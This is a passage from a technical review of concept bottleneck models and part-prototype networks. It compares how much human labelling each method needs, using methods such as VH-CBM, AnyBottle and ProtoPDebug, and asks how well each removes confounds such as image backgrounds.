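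Concept labels can also reduce the number of images a model needs. On the X-rays, the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it, but it needed more labels. A quarter of the 21,340 training X-rays is 5,335, and with one grade and ten concept labels each they need 58,685 labels, against 21,340 grades for the full set. The bottleneck is cheaper only if ten concept labels cost less than three times as much as obtaining and grading another X-ray. That may hold in medicine, where a new image can require an invasive procedure and the doctor already has the current one on the screen. There was no such benefit on the birds, where the standard and joint models were the most accurate at every training set size and the joint model was only slightly ahead on the smaller ones.

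Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case to explain when concepts save data. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions, all relationships are linear, and random noise affects both the concepts and the target. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. The *excess error* is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

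$$\frac{K/d+r}{1+r}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and $r=0.1$, the bound is 0.11 / 1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about a half. Carefully labelled concepts therefore help much more than noisy ones, and a short list helps more than a long one, provided it still determines the target.

The test with shuffled backgrounds is the most direct evidence about confounds. The joint model misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for the standard network. In training, each background appears with only one species, but an attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species and so appears against many backgrounds. The background is therefore less useful for predicting "black wing" than for predicting the species. Concept labels don't remove the problem, since the joint model's error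 rate still rose from 19.9% to 48.2% when the backgrounds were shuffled. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025, revised 2026), Huang, Lai and Yue later masked the backgrounds of CUB photographs, and an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because masked images look unfamiliar, but the result suggests that a model trained on concept labels can still depend on the background.

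### What each correction is worth

To measure the effect of corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts on each X-ray reduced the error in grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They used the same two concepts every time, chosen because they had helped most on separate data. A radiologist would have to supply 20,000 values to get this benefit for 10,000 patients.

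On the bird images, each answer corrected a whole group of related attributes, such as all the possible wing colours, and accuracy improved substantially only after several groups had been corrected. The experimenters chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. But they took the true values from a table with one entry per species, so each correction contained information about the species that a person looking at a single photograph might not have. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic.

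How a model is trained matters more after corrections than before. On the X-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two when it relied on its own concept predictions, but more accurate once the experimenters had corrected all ten concepts. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly worse when given the true values, because its scores no longer matched the named concepts. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer instead of a small network, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

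### The price of the labels

All of these results depend on concept labels for the whole training set. CUB has 11,788 photographs, each labelled for 112 attributes, which makes 1.3 million labels. The crowdworkers who supplied them often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. The vote reduces the labels to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes. This table has 22,400 entries, less than 2% of the original number, and a birdwatcher might be able to fill it in without looking at any training photographs. However, it ignores differences of sex and age within a species, as well as parts hidden from the camera. Saralajew and colleagues later examined how closely such labels match the images.

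The table works because birds of one species look much alike. Patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different signs, so each X-ray needs its own labels. Even though radiologists read these X-rays for research, they assessed most of the signs only in people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else and discarded eight of the 18 available concepts because hardly any X-rays showed them.

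One way to reduce labelling is to use fewer concepts. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* tested this on CUB with random subsets of the concepts.

 

In that 2023 paper, an independently trained model identified 76.0% of the birds with all the concepts, 74.7% with half of them, 62.0% with a quarter and 33.6% with a tenth, so half the labels were nearly unnecessary. A jointly trained model's accuracy fell from 80.1% with all the concepts to 75.2% with a tenth. It probably stored other information about the species in the few remaining concept scores, which is called leakage, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a tenth of the concepts is enough.

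Another way is to keep every concept and label only some of the data. Huang and colleagues trained three models on CUB with all, 20% and 10% of the concept labels. The first was an ordinary joint bottleneck. The second came from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022). It gives each concept two lists of numbers instead of a single score, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability. A person corrects a concept by switching fully to one of the lists. The third was their own model, an ordinary bottleneck whose internal feature detectors are sorted into 16 groups. An added penalty encourages detectors to respond alike within a group and differently across groups.

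| Model | Species accuracy, all labels | 20% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 65.3% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 68.8% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Grouped detectors | 68.7% | 63.7% | 63.5% |

With a tenth of the labels, the ordinary model kept 16% of its species accuracy, the embedding model 86% and the grouped model 92%. Huang and colleagues suggest that detectors that already respond to the same concept need fewer labels to identify it. The figures come from single training runs on one dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The ordinary model's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, much less than its species accuracy. Because most attributes are absent from most birds, a model can score well on concepts by marking nearly all of them absent.

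### Spreading a few expert labels

A vision-language model such as CLIP can label concepts without an annotator, but its labels are often wrong. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar images near one another. Debole and colleagues argue that this arrangement is more reliable than the model's score for how well a single phrase matches a single image. In their model, VH-CBM, an expert labels the concepts on a few images, and the labels then spread to nearby images.

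A *Gaussian process* does the spreading. It is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function assigns a concept score to every point in the embedding space. Before anyone labels an image, many smooth functions are plausible. Each label makes the functions that disagree with it less probable. A formula called the kernel determines how far the influence of a label extends:

$$\kappa(z_a,z_b)=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a-z_b\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

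where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the embeddings of two images, $\alpha$ sets how widely the scores vary, and $\rho$ sets the distance over which two images still resemble each other. The program learns both settings from the labelled images.

The process provides both an estimate of an image's score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. As a simplified example, suppose that $\alpha=1$ and $\rho=1.41$, the program's starting values, and that the expert has given one image a score of exactly 1. Without that label, the estimate for any other image would be 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For an image at distance 1 from the labelled one, the kernel is 0.78, so the estimate rises to 0.78 and the standard deviation falls to 0.63. For an image at distance 3, the kernel is 0.10, so the estimate is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.99, nearly the same as without the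 label.

VH-CBM fits a separate process for each concept. For concepts with mutually exclusive values, such as colour, it computes a score for each value and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A linear layer then learns to predict the task label from the concept scores, using all the training images. Every image still needs a task label, and someone still has to draw up the list of concepts.

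The standard deviations also help to choose what the expert should label next. The experiments began with 40 fully labelled images and added labels in five rounds. On CelebA, which has 39 concepts in this experiment, each round went as follows:

1. The program drew 95 images at random, which gave 95 × 39 = 3,705 pairs of an image and a concept.
2. It ranked the pairs by the uncertainty of the Gaussian process.
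3. The expert's labels for the 2,340 most uncertain pairs went into the training data, as many labels as 60 fully annotated images would provide.

Drawing the images at random first keeps the program from requesting labels for many near-identical images in one uncertain region. After five rounds, the experts had supplied as many labels as 340 fully labelled images would contain. The table gives the F1 scores for the concepts, averaged over "present" and "absent" so that a model gains little by always predicting the more common answer.

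| Dataset | Share labelled | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels | Ordinary bottleneck, same share | Best of three models with machine labels only | VH-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.71% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CelebA faces | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| CUB birds | 7.0% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With the same share of labels, VH-CBM detected concepts better than the ordinary bottleneck on every dataset, and it always beat the models that relied on machine labels. The headline figure of about 1% applies to the shapes and the faces. The CUB result in the last column used 7% of the data, or about 38,000 expert labels. Debole and colleagues also report a clear advantage on CUB with less than 1% of the data labelled, but the concepts were less accurate with so few labels.

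The choice of what to label contributed little to these scores. When the experimenters labelled random images completely instead, VH-CBM scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the four datasets. With embeddings from DINO, an image model trained without text, random labelling did as well or better on all four. Choosing uncertain pairs can also take the expert more time, because the same number of labels may be spread over 95 images instead of 60. Refitting took about 45 minutes on CUB and CelebA, which is too long for an expert to wait at the screen between rounds.

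DINO also gave better concept scores than CLIP on CUB (0.89 against 0.82). The method therefore needs embeddings that place similar images together, and it seems to matter less whether the embedding model was trained with text.

The ordinary bottleneck did much better here than in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Its F1 score for the species was 0.63 with 7% of the CUB labels and 0.69 with all of them. Debole and colleagues trained it sequentially, whereas Huang and colleagues used joint training, and the two groups measured accuracy differently. Evidently, scarce concept labels do not always reduce accuracy to 16% of its full level.

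### Using frequencies in place of labels

Medical images are a harder case, because the concepts are subtle and only specialists can label them. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained bottleneck models to tell malignant from benign breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. The concepts are signs that radiologists look for, such as a spiky margin. Every image has a diagnosis, but only some patients' images have concept labels. For the others, the model uses the frequency of each sign in benign and malignant cases.

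The training objective adds up four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{diag}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_d\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_r\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first measures errors in the diagnosis for all patients, and the second measures errors in the concepts for patients who have concept labels. The third takes a group of patients without concept labels who share a diagnosis, and compares the model's average prediction for a sign with the sign's expected frequency in that group. Suppose 60% of malignant masses have spiky margins. If the predictions for a batch of unlabelled malignant masses average 30%, this term pushes the average up without specifying which masses have the sign. Druck and colleagues applied the same principle by setting a target for the average prediction over all posts containing "puck".

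The frequencies also give the final layer its starting weights. For concept $k$ the weight is

$$w_k=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{malignant}\mid c_k=1)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{malignant}\mid c_k=0)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If benign and malignant masses are equally common in the example, 92% of the masses with spiky margins are malignant and 30% of those without. The starting weight is then about $2.49+0.87=3.35$. The fourth term of the objective keeps the weights close to these values.

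Ma and Gilhuijs measured concept detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the sign gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the results when 10% of the patients had concept labels.

| Task | Ordinary bottleneck | With frequencies | Diagnosis AUC, with frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 |
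| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 |

Labels from vision-language models alone scored around 0.50, no better than guessing, even though these models were trained on mammograms and chest scans paired with radiologists' reports. A model trained on such reports may learn to recognise broad findings in an organ but not the shape of a tumour's edge.

The starting weights accounted for most of the improvement. Averaged over runs with 0% to 20% of the patients labelled, the concept AUC for masses was 0.716 with the full method, 0.653 with random starting weights and 0.719 without the frequency term. The diagnosis can train the concept detectors through the final layer, and it adjusts their scores in the right direction when the weights have the right sign. If "spiky margin" started with a negative weight, training on malignant masses would lower its score. However, a detector that merely tracks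 malignancy will also have an AUC above 0.50 for any concept associated with malignancy, so part of the gain may reflect the diagnosis more than the concept.

The main results also relied on more annotation than the 10% figure suggests, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the frequencies from the concept labels of the training patients, including those whose individual labels they withheld from the model. They also ran a version with frequencies based on general radiological knowledge, which needs no such labels.

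| Task | Ordinary bottleneck | Frequencies from general knowledge | Frequencies from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

These are concept AUCs averaged over the same 0% to 20% range. General knowledge alone provided about three quarters of the gain for the two breast tasks and nearly all of it for the nodules. A statement such as "spiky margins are common in malignant masses and rare in benign ones" is a concept judgement. The 18 concepts for masses need 36 frequencies, one each for malignant and benign masses, while labelling every concept on all 1,318 training images takes nearly 24,000 labels.

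A doctor could also correct the remaining concept mistakes at test time. When the experimenters replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true value, the diagnosis AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules, but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. The test assumes a doctor who knows which predictions are wrong and always gives the right value.

### Bottlenecks without human concept labels

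Other methods get their concept labels from a machine instead of people. The three such models in the comparison by Debole and colleagues start from a list of concepts and use a vision-language model to detect them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that a list written in advance may omit concepts the task requires or include ones a model cannot learn from the data. A list written by a language model can even include properties that no image shows, such as "spicy" or "loud".

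Their alternative takes the concepts from a network already trained on the task. A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, describes each image's embedding as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Many of these units respond to one recognisable pattern. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares images that activate a unit with others that don't and proposes a name for it. Because the name may be wrong, the language model then marks the named concept as present or absent on up to 1,000 images, in grids of 25, and a bottleneck model learns from these labels. The images still have to be labelled, but the language model does this in about 40 requests per concept, without human annotators.

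*AnyBottle* dispenses with concept labels altogether. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, also start from the units of a sparse autoencoder, and they use an ordinary classifier, the *teacher*, to decide which units to keep. After choosing a first unit, the program repeats these steps:

1. It fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the units chosen so far and finds the images with the largest remaining error.
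2. On those images, it looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. It adds the unit active in those regions that best accounts for the remaining error.
4. It retrains the bottleneck, and stops when the accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves.

On a set of everyday objects, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped classify golf balls. Averaged over six image datasets, the final bottleneck had 145 concepts and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. With units chosen at random it needed 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate. On news articles, 94 concepts matched the 90.4% accuracy of a classifier that used more than 31,000 units.

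Labelling 145 concepts by hand on 10,000 images would take 1.45 million labels. AnyBottle needs none, but a person should still check the names an automatic system gives the concepts at the end. At five images per concept, the number Bontempelli and colleagues used for bird photographs, this check would take 725 views. Checking the thousands of units in a full autoencoder would take far longer, so a large part of the saving comes from the short list of concepts.

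In return, people lose control over the vocabulary. A hospital may want a diagnosis in terms of bone spurs and joint space because its doctors use those terms, but AnyBottle can't guarantee either concept. It can select only concepts that the autoencoder contains, and it selects those the teacher depends on, whether or not the teacher should. If the teacher recognises waterbirds by the water, the bottleneck will probably include a concept for water. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a short list makes such shortcuts easier to notice and revise. That is plausible, but they did not test it with people. A short list worked least well for skin lesions, the most specialised of their image tasks, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy.

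Without a vocabulary fixed in advance, it is also hard to measure whether the concepts are right. Debole and colleagues left methods of this kind out of their comparison because no true labels exist for concepts discovered by a program. Stammer and colleagues instead measure whether the images that most strongly activate a concept resemble one another, and by this measure AnyBottle did better than four other annotation-free methods in nearly all comparisons. A concept can pass that test and still be given the wrong name, which would make corrections to it unreliable. By contrast, a doctor who corrects "bone spur" in a model trained on radiologists' labels knows what the correction means.

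## Forbidding a learned image part: ProtoPDebug against pixel masks

When a user rejects an image part in ProtoPDebug, further training steers the network away from anything that resembles it. This changes the network itself, unlike a test-time correction to a concept bottleneck model. Bontempelli and colleagues tested this method against pixel masks on the same type of network with the same fault, so theirs is the most direct comparison of concept-level with example-level supervision.

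### How a part-prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the part-prototype network. It learns from task labels alone, without anyone marking parts of the images. The first layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and describe each cell by a list of numbers $q$, 128 of them in ProtoPDebug. A part-prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. The network measures how well a cell matches it by the activation

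$$\mathrm{act}(p,q)=\ln\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\lVert p-q\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the value finite when they are identical. The activation is large for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The network computes it for all 49 cells and keeps the largest value, so a part-prototype for a sparrow's head can respond to a head anywhere in the photograph.

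Each part-prototype belongs to one class. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of part-prototype $j$ on photograph $x$, the score of class $y$ is

$$s_y(x)=\sum_j w_j^y\,a_j(x)$$

The weight $w_j^y$ starts at 1 if the part-prototype belongs to class $y$ and at −0.5 if it belongs to another class, and the last stage of training adjusts it. The network converts the scores into probabilities.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a clay-coloured sparrow. The part-prototype for that species' head had an activation of 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head had an activation of 1.447 (about 0.31). If the network had only these two part-prototypes, the starting weights would give the clay-coloured sparrow a score of 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow a score of 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The probability of the right species would be 98%.

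Training minimises the classification error plus two other terms. The *cluster cost* is low when every training image has a cell close to some part-prototype of its own class. The *separation cost* is low when the cells of each image are far from the part-prototypes of all other classes. From time to time, Chen and colleagues also replace each part-prototype with the closest cell from a training image of its class, so that a person can look at the corresponding piece of a real photograph.

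A confound can satisfy both loss terms better than a real part of the bird can. A beak looks different from the side and from the front, and related species may have similar beaks. A blue square stamped on every photograph of one species looks the same each time and never appears with another species, so a part-prototype can easily settle on it. This type of network at least makes the fault visible, because the activations of the 49 cells, enlarged to the size of the photograph, form a heat map that peaks on the square.

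### Penalising what lies outside a mask

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the penalty for responding to pixels outside a mask. In this version, the response to a pixel is how much the sum of the logarithms of all the predicted probabilities changes when that pixel changes slightly.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the square masked in every training image, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network reached on the original digits. Masks can therefore remove a confound completely, at least from a small network and when every training image has a mask.

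Ross and colleagues needed fewer masks in another experiment, which used images of 5 × 5 pixels in which either the corners or the top row revealed the class. Stopping a network from relying on the corners took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough, which suggests that how often training applies a correction can matter as much as how many corrections a person supplies.

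The corners of these tiny images are always in the same place, so one mask fits every image, which would not work for photographs of birds. Ross and colleagues still kept the annotation specific to each example because, they point out, an input's relevance often depends on context, which a single list of irrelevant inputs for the whole dataset would ignore.

*IAIA-BL* (2021) adapted the idea to part-prototype networks that classify breast masses in mammograms. Some of the mammograms had fine masks by a radiologist, and others had only a rough outline of the lesion. As *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a fine mask covers only the region relevant to the type of margin, such as a spiky edge. Bontempelli and colleagues write the penalty as

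$$\frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m,y)\in D}\Big(\sum_{p\in P^y}\lVert(1-m)\odot\mathrm{attr}(p,x)\rVert+\sum_{p\notin P^y}\lVert\mathrm{attr}(p,x)\rVert\Big)$$

where $D$ is the training set, $P^y$ contains the part-prototypes of the right class, $m$ is 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathrm{attr}(p,x)$ is the heat map of part-prototype $p$. The first inner sum penalises part-prototypes of the right class for activating outside the mask. The second penalises all other part-prototypes for activating anywhere.

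The penalty applies only when training reaches a photograph with a mask. In principle, even one mask could affect the whole dataset, because the penalty moves a part-prototype that the network uses for every photograph. But on all the unmasked photographs of the species, the blue square still lowers the classification error and the cluster cost, so training on them moves the part-prototype back toward the square and works against the penalty from a handful of masks.

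### One round of debugging

The simplest concept-level correction is to delete the bad part-prototype. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), people corrected a related model for medical images by disabling unwanted part-prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues show why this can fail when the confound is strong. In one of their networks, both part-prototypes of a species had learned the same coloured square, so deleting them would have left the species with none. When they added a training term to make the two differ, the second one responded to an irrelevant patch. The square was enough to classify the training images, so training put little pressure on the network to learn anything about the bird. Retraining after a deletion doesn't help by itself, because another part-prototype can pick up the same square.

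ProtoPDebug therefore stores what the person has rejected and uses it in further training. A session goes as follows:

1. For each part-prototype, the program finds the training images on which it activates most and highlights the region responsible.
2. The person looks at each highlighted region and may reject it as a confound or approve it as a good part.
3. The program cuts the region out of the image, as a box that contains 95% of the activation, and converts it into a list of numbers like those of the cells. It stores rejected cut-outs in a set $F$ and approved ones in a set $V$. A rejection can apply to one class or to all of them.
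4. The program trains the network further, with one extra loss for each set.
5. The person inspects the new part-prototypes, and the session ends when none of them looks confounded.

The *forgetting loss* is the average, over the $v$ classes, of the strongest activation of any part-prototype on any cut-out forbidden for its class:

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P^y,\ f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

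The *remembering loss* rewards activation on approved cut-outs, and for each class it considers the weakest one:

$$\ell_{\text{rem}}=-\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \min_{p\in P^y,\ u\in V_y}\mathrm{act}(p,u)$$

Training minimises the network's ordinary loss $\ell$ plus both of these:

$$\ell+\lambda_f\,\ell_{\text{for}}+\lambda_r\,\ell_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose a network has five classes, and one part-prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from a stored blue square. Its activation on the square is ln(1.01 / 0.01), or about 4.6. Bontempelli and colleagues set $\lambda_f$ to 100 for the birds, so the part-prototype adds 100 × 4.6 / 5 = 92 to the loss. By comparison, the classification error of a network that guesses among five classes is only about 1.6. At a squared distance of 1, the part-prototype would add 14, and at 10 it would add 1.9. Training will therefore move the part-prototype away from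 the square even if some training images become harder to classify.

The forgetting loss resembles the separation cost, which also pushes part-prototypes away from certain image regions. But the forgetting loss depends only on the stored cut-outs, not on the images in the training set as the separation cost does. So the blue square stays forbidden in every training step and later round, whichever photographs the program uses.

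As a side effect of taking the minimum over all pairs, the remembering loss pulls every part-prototype of a class towards every approved cut-out. If a person approves both a beak and a foot, no part-prototype can closely match both, so the loss pulls each part-prototype towards a compromise between them. Bontempelli and colleagues gave this loss no weight in the bird experiments and a weight of only 0.01 in the last stage of the X-ray experiment, so the effect was probably small.

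ProtoPDebug also leaves out the step that replaces each part-prototype with a cell from a training image, because that step moved part-prototypes closer to the confounds. Without it, a part-prototype may not exactly match any part of a training image, so the person judges it by the image regions closest to it.

### Three corrections against 150 masks

For the controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues used the first five species in CUB: three albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. They placed a coloured square at a random position in the training photographs of two of the albatross species and the auklet, with a different colour for each species. The 132 test photographs had no squares. Every network had two part-prototypes per species.

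ProtoPDebug received one cut-out for each of the three squares. Networks with the IAIA-BL penalty received masks for three photographs, or for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training set. The five species have 150 training photographs before the program adds rotated and distorted copies, so a person would have to draw about 8, 30 or 150 masks to reach those percentages. Two more networks trained without corrections, one on the photographs with squares and the other on clean photographs.

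All the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly. On the test photographs, the uncorrected network did much worse than the one trained on clean photographs. Three masks didn't improve it. More masks helped, but even with a mask for every photograph, the network did worse than the clean one. ProtoPDebug matched the clean network with three corrections. These results are averages over at least 15 runs.

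One objection is that the forgetting loss was much stronger than the mask penalty. Bontempelli and colleagues gave the forgetting loss a weight of 100 and the mask penalty 0.001. The mask penalty is also averaged over training images, so three masks contribute very little to it, while the forgetting loss applies in full at every step. Ross and colleagues needed only a twentieth as many masks when they put some into every batch, and they recommended a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the classification error. Three masks might have achieved more under those conditions.

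Bontempelli and colleagues tested penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100 and kept the one that scored best on the test photographs, which should favour the mask method if anything. Larger weights gave inconsistent results. Rare application of the penalty is also unlikely to explain why the method failed with a mask on every photograph, since the penalty then applied to all of them. But Ross and colleagues got complete masks to work on images of digits, so the failure may be specific to this penalty and this type of network.

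The experimenters also knew about the squares in advance, because they had planted them, and they supplied the three cut-outs before training began. The test therefore measures what a correction achieves once someone has found the fault. A person who didn't know about the squares would first have had to inspect the part-prototypes. With two part-prototypes for each of five species and five images for each part-prototype, that means viewing 50 images. The comparison between three corrections and 150 masks doesn't count this search. Even with the squares forbidden, ProtoPDebug occasionally relied on water, which had not been forbidden.

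### Lay reviewers and natural backgrounds

The second bird experiment had no planted confounds. To find species that a network recognises by their surroundings, Bontempelli and colleagues trained one network on whole photographs and another on birds without backgrounds. They tested both on images in which each bird appeared against another species' background and chose the 20 species with the largest difference in F1. They then repeated the procedure on those 20 and debugged the worst five. The gains therefore come from species where the background did the most harm, so an average species would probably gain less.

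The reviewers came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. All were laypeople and native speakers of English, and a new group of ten reviewed each round. Reviewers saw one highlighted patch at a time and said whether it covered some part of the bird or almost only background, which requires no knowledge of birds. The program stored a patch as a confound if at least 80% of the group called it background. A part-prototype passed if the program had stored no confound from the image that activated it most.

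| Round | Patches shown | Background | Part of the bird | Less than 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

The reviewers agreed with one another 96% of the time and took about six seconds per image. Those whose answers matched the others' on five randomly chosen images received a bonus. This gave them a financial reason to agree, but the question was so easy that the bonus probably rewarded care more than conformity.

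In the first round, the network relied on branches for two of the species and on sky for a third. After the correction it mostly avoided these, but it began to use the sea for another species, and the reviewers had to reject that too. In Bontempelli and colleagues' earlier version of the experiment, a chain took the place of the branches. Removing one confound can expose the next, and reviewers can't tell from a single round of inspection how many there will be. After two rounds of corrections, every part-prototype passed, although three background patches remained. The stopping rule allows these because they were not on the most activated images.

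The earlier version of the paper had the same figures for the uncorrected network but no lay reviewers. The table compares the F1 scores of the corrected networks in both versions, with averages calculated from the rows.

| Species | Uncorrected | Corrected, earlier version | Corrected, with lay reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
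| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

With the lay reviewers, F1 rose by 0.26 for both the flycatcher and the violetear, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the other three species. The average gain was 0.13, about twice that of the earlier version. The flycatcher had gained only 0.02 in the earlier version, so a single debugging session is weak evidence of how much a species will benefit. The scores for single species are also imprecise, because each has only about 28 test photographs.

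The part-prototypes improved more consistently. Bontempelli and colleagues measured *activation precision*, the share of a part-prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird. The average over all ten part-prototypes rose 18 points, from 0.72 to 0.90. They report a gain of 22 points because their starting average of 0.68 includes only the first of each species' two part-prototypes. The most extreme case was a violetear part-prototype, which rose from 0.27 to 0.89.

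This experiment shows that untrained people can supply useful verdicts, but it didn't include a network trained with masks, so the evidence that verdicts work better than masks comes only from the experiment with coloured squares. The CBDebug experiments later tested ProtoPDebug on Waterbirds and MetaShift.

### Chest X-rays

In a further test, a network had to distinguish patients with COVID-19 from patients with no disease using chest X-rays. An earlier study had found that classifiers trained on these images depend heavily on traces of the recording equipment and text printed on the image. The training set had 7,390 negative and 250 positive X-rays. The test set came from two other collections and had 1,147 negative and 597 positive X-rays.

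Members of the research team gave the feedback themselves and rejected only obvious confounds, such as regions outside the body or on the arms and elbows. F1 on the test set rose from 0.26 to 0.54 by the fourth round. The remembering loss contributed much of this gain. When Bontempelli and colleagues repeated the last two rounds without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. Forbidding confounds doesn't necessarily lead the network to use the lungs, so it helps to show it some relevant regions as well.

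The rise from 0.26 to 0.54 is real progress, but the corrected network is still far from usable for diagnosis. In the test with coloured squares, Bontempelli and colleagues used *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class. If they did the same here, a program that diagnosed COVID in every patient would score about 0.26, and one that tossed a coin about 0.49. The uncorrected network did diagnose COVID far too often. The corrections turned a useless classifier into one slightly better than chance. Bontempelli and colleagues expect that the network would improve further if a radiologist indicated which regions of the lungs matter.

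### Counting what the reviewers looked at

In the experiment with natural backgrounds, the reviewers' verdicts produced 28 stored confounds over three rounds. Each round involved ten part-prototypes with five images each, which makes 150 image views over the three rounds. The five species have 30 training photographs each, also 150, so a reviewer looked at images as often as someone who drew a mask on every training photograph, although some photographs probably came up more than once and others never.

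The saving must then come from the time spent on each image. The reviewers judged 249 patches in the three rounds, because one image could contain several. At six seconds per patch, one person would need about 25 minutes. Drawing 150 masks in that time would leave ten seconds for each, hardly enough to trace the outline of a bird. But ten reviewers judged every patch, so the whole experiment used about four hours of judging, enough for one person to spend 100 seconds on each mask. Bontempelli and colleagues didn't time anyone drawing masks, so it isn't clear that the crowd saved any work. With 96% agreement, two or three reviewers per patch would probably have been enough, and would have kept most of the saving.

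There is also the wait between rounds, since each training run took between 5 and 30 minutes on a machine with two graphics processors.

The X-rays are a much better case for concept-level feedback. With two classes, two part-prototypes per class and ten images per part-prototype, each round takes 40 views, so four rounds take 160. Full annotation would need a mask for each of the 7,640 training X-rays, so the number of views is about 2% of the number of masks.

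The saving shrinks as the number of part-prototypes grows. A network for all 200 species in CUB with two part-prototypes per species would need 2,000 views per round. With ten per species, as Chen and colleagues used, it would need 10,000. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, so one round of inspection would involve more images than masking the entire training set, although viewing an image would still take much less time than masking one.

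## Describing a classifier's error in a sentence: Clarify

ProtoPDebug works only on networks with part-prototypes, but Clarify starts from an ordinary classifier. It uses a person's short description of the classifier's mistakes to retrain it on the images it already has. Lee and colleagues tested whether people without a background in machine learning can write these descriptions, and how close the retrained classifier comes to one trained with group labels.

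### Comparing right and wrong answers

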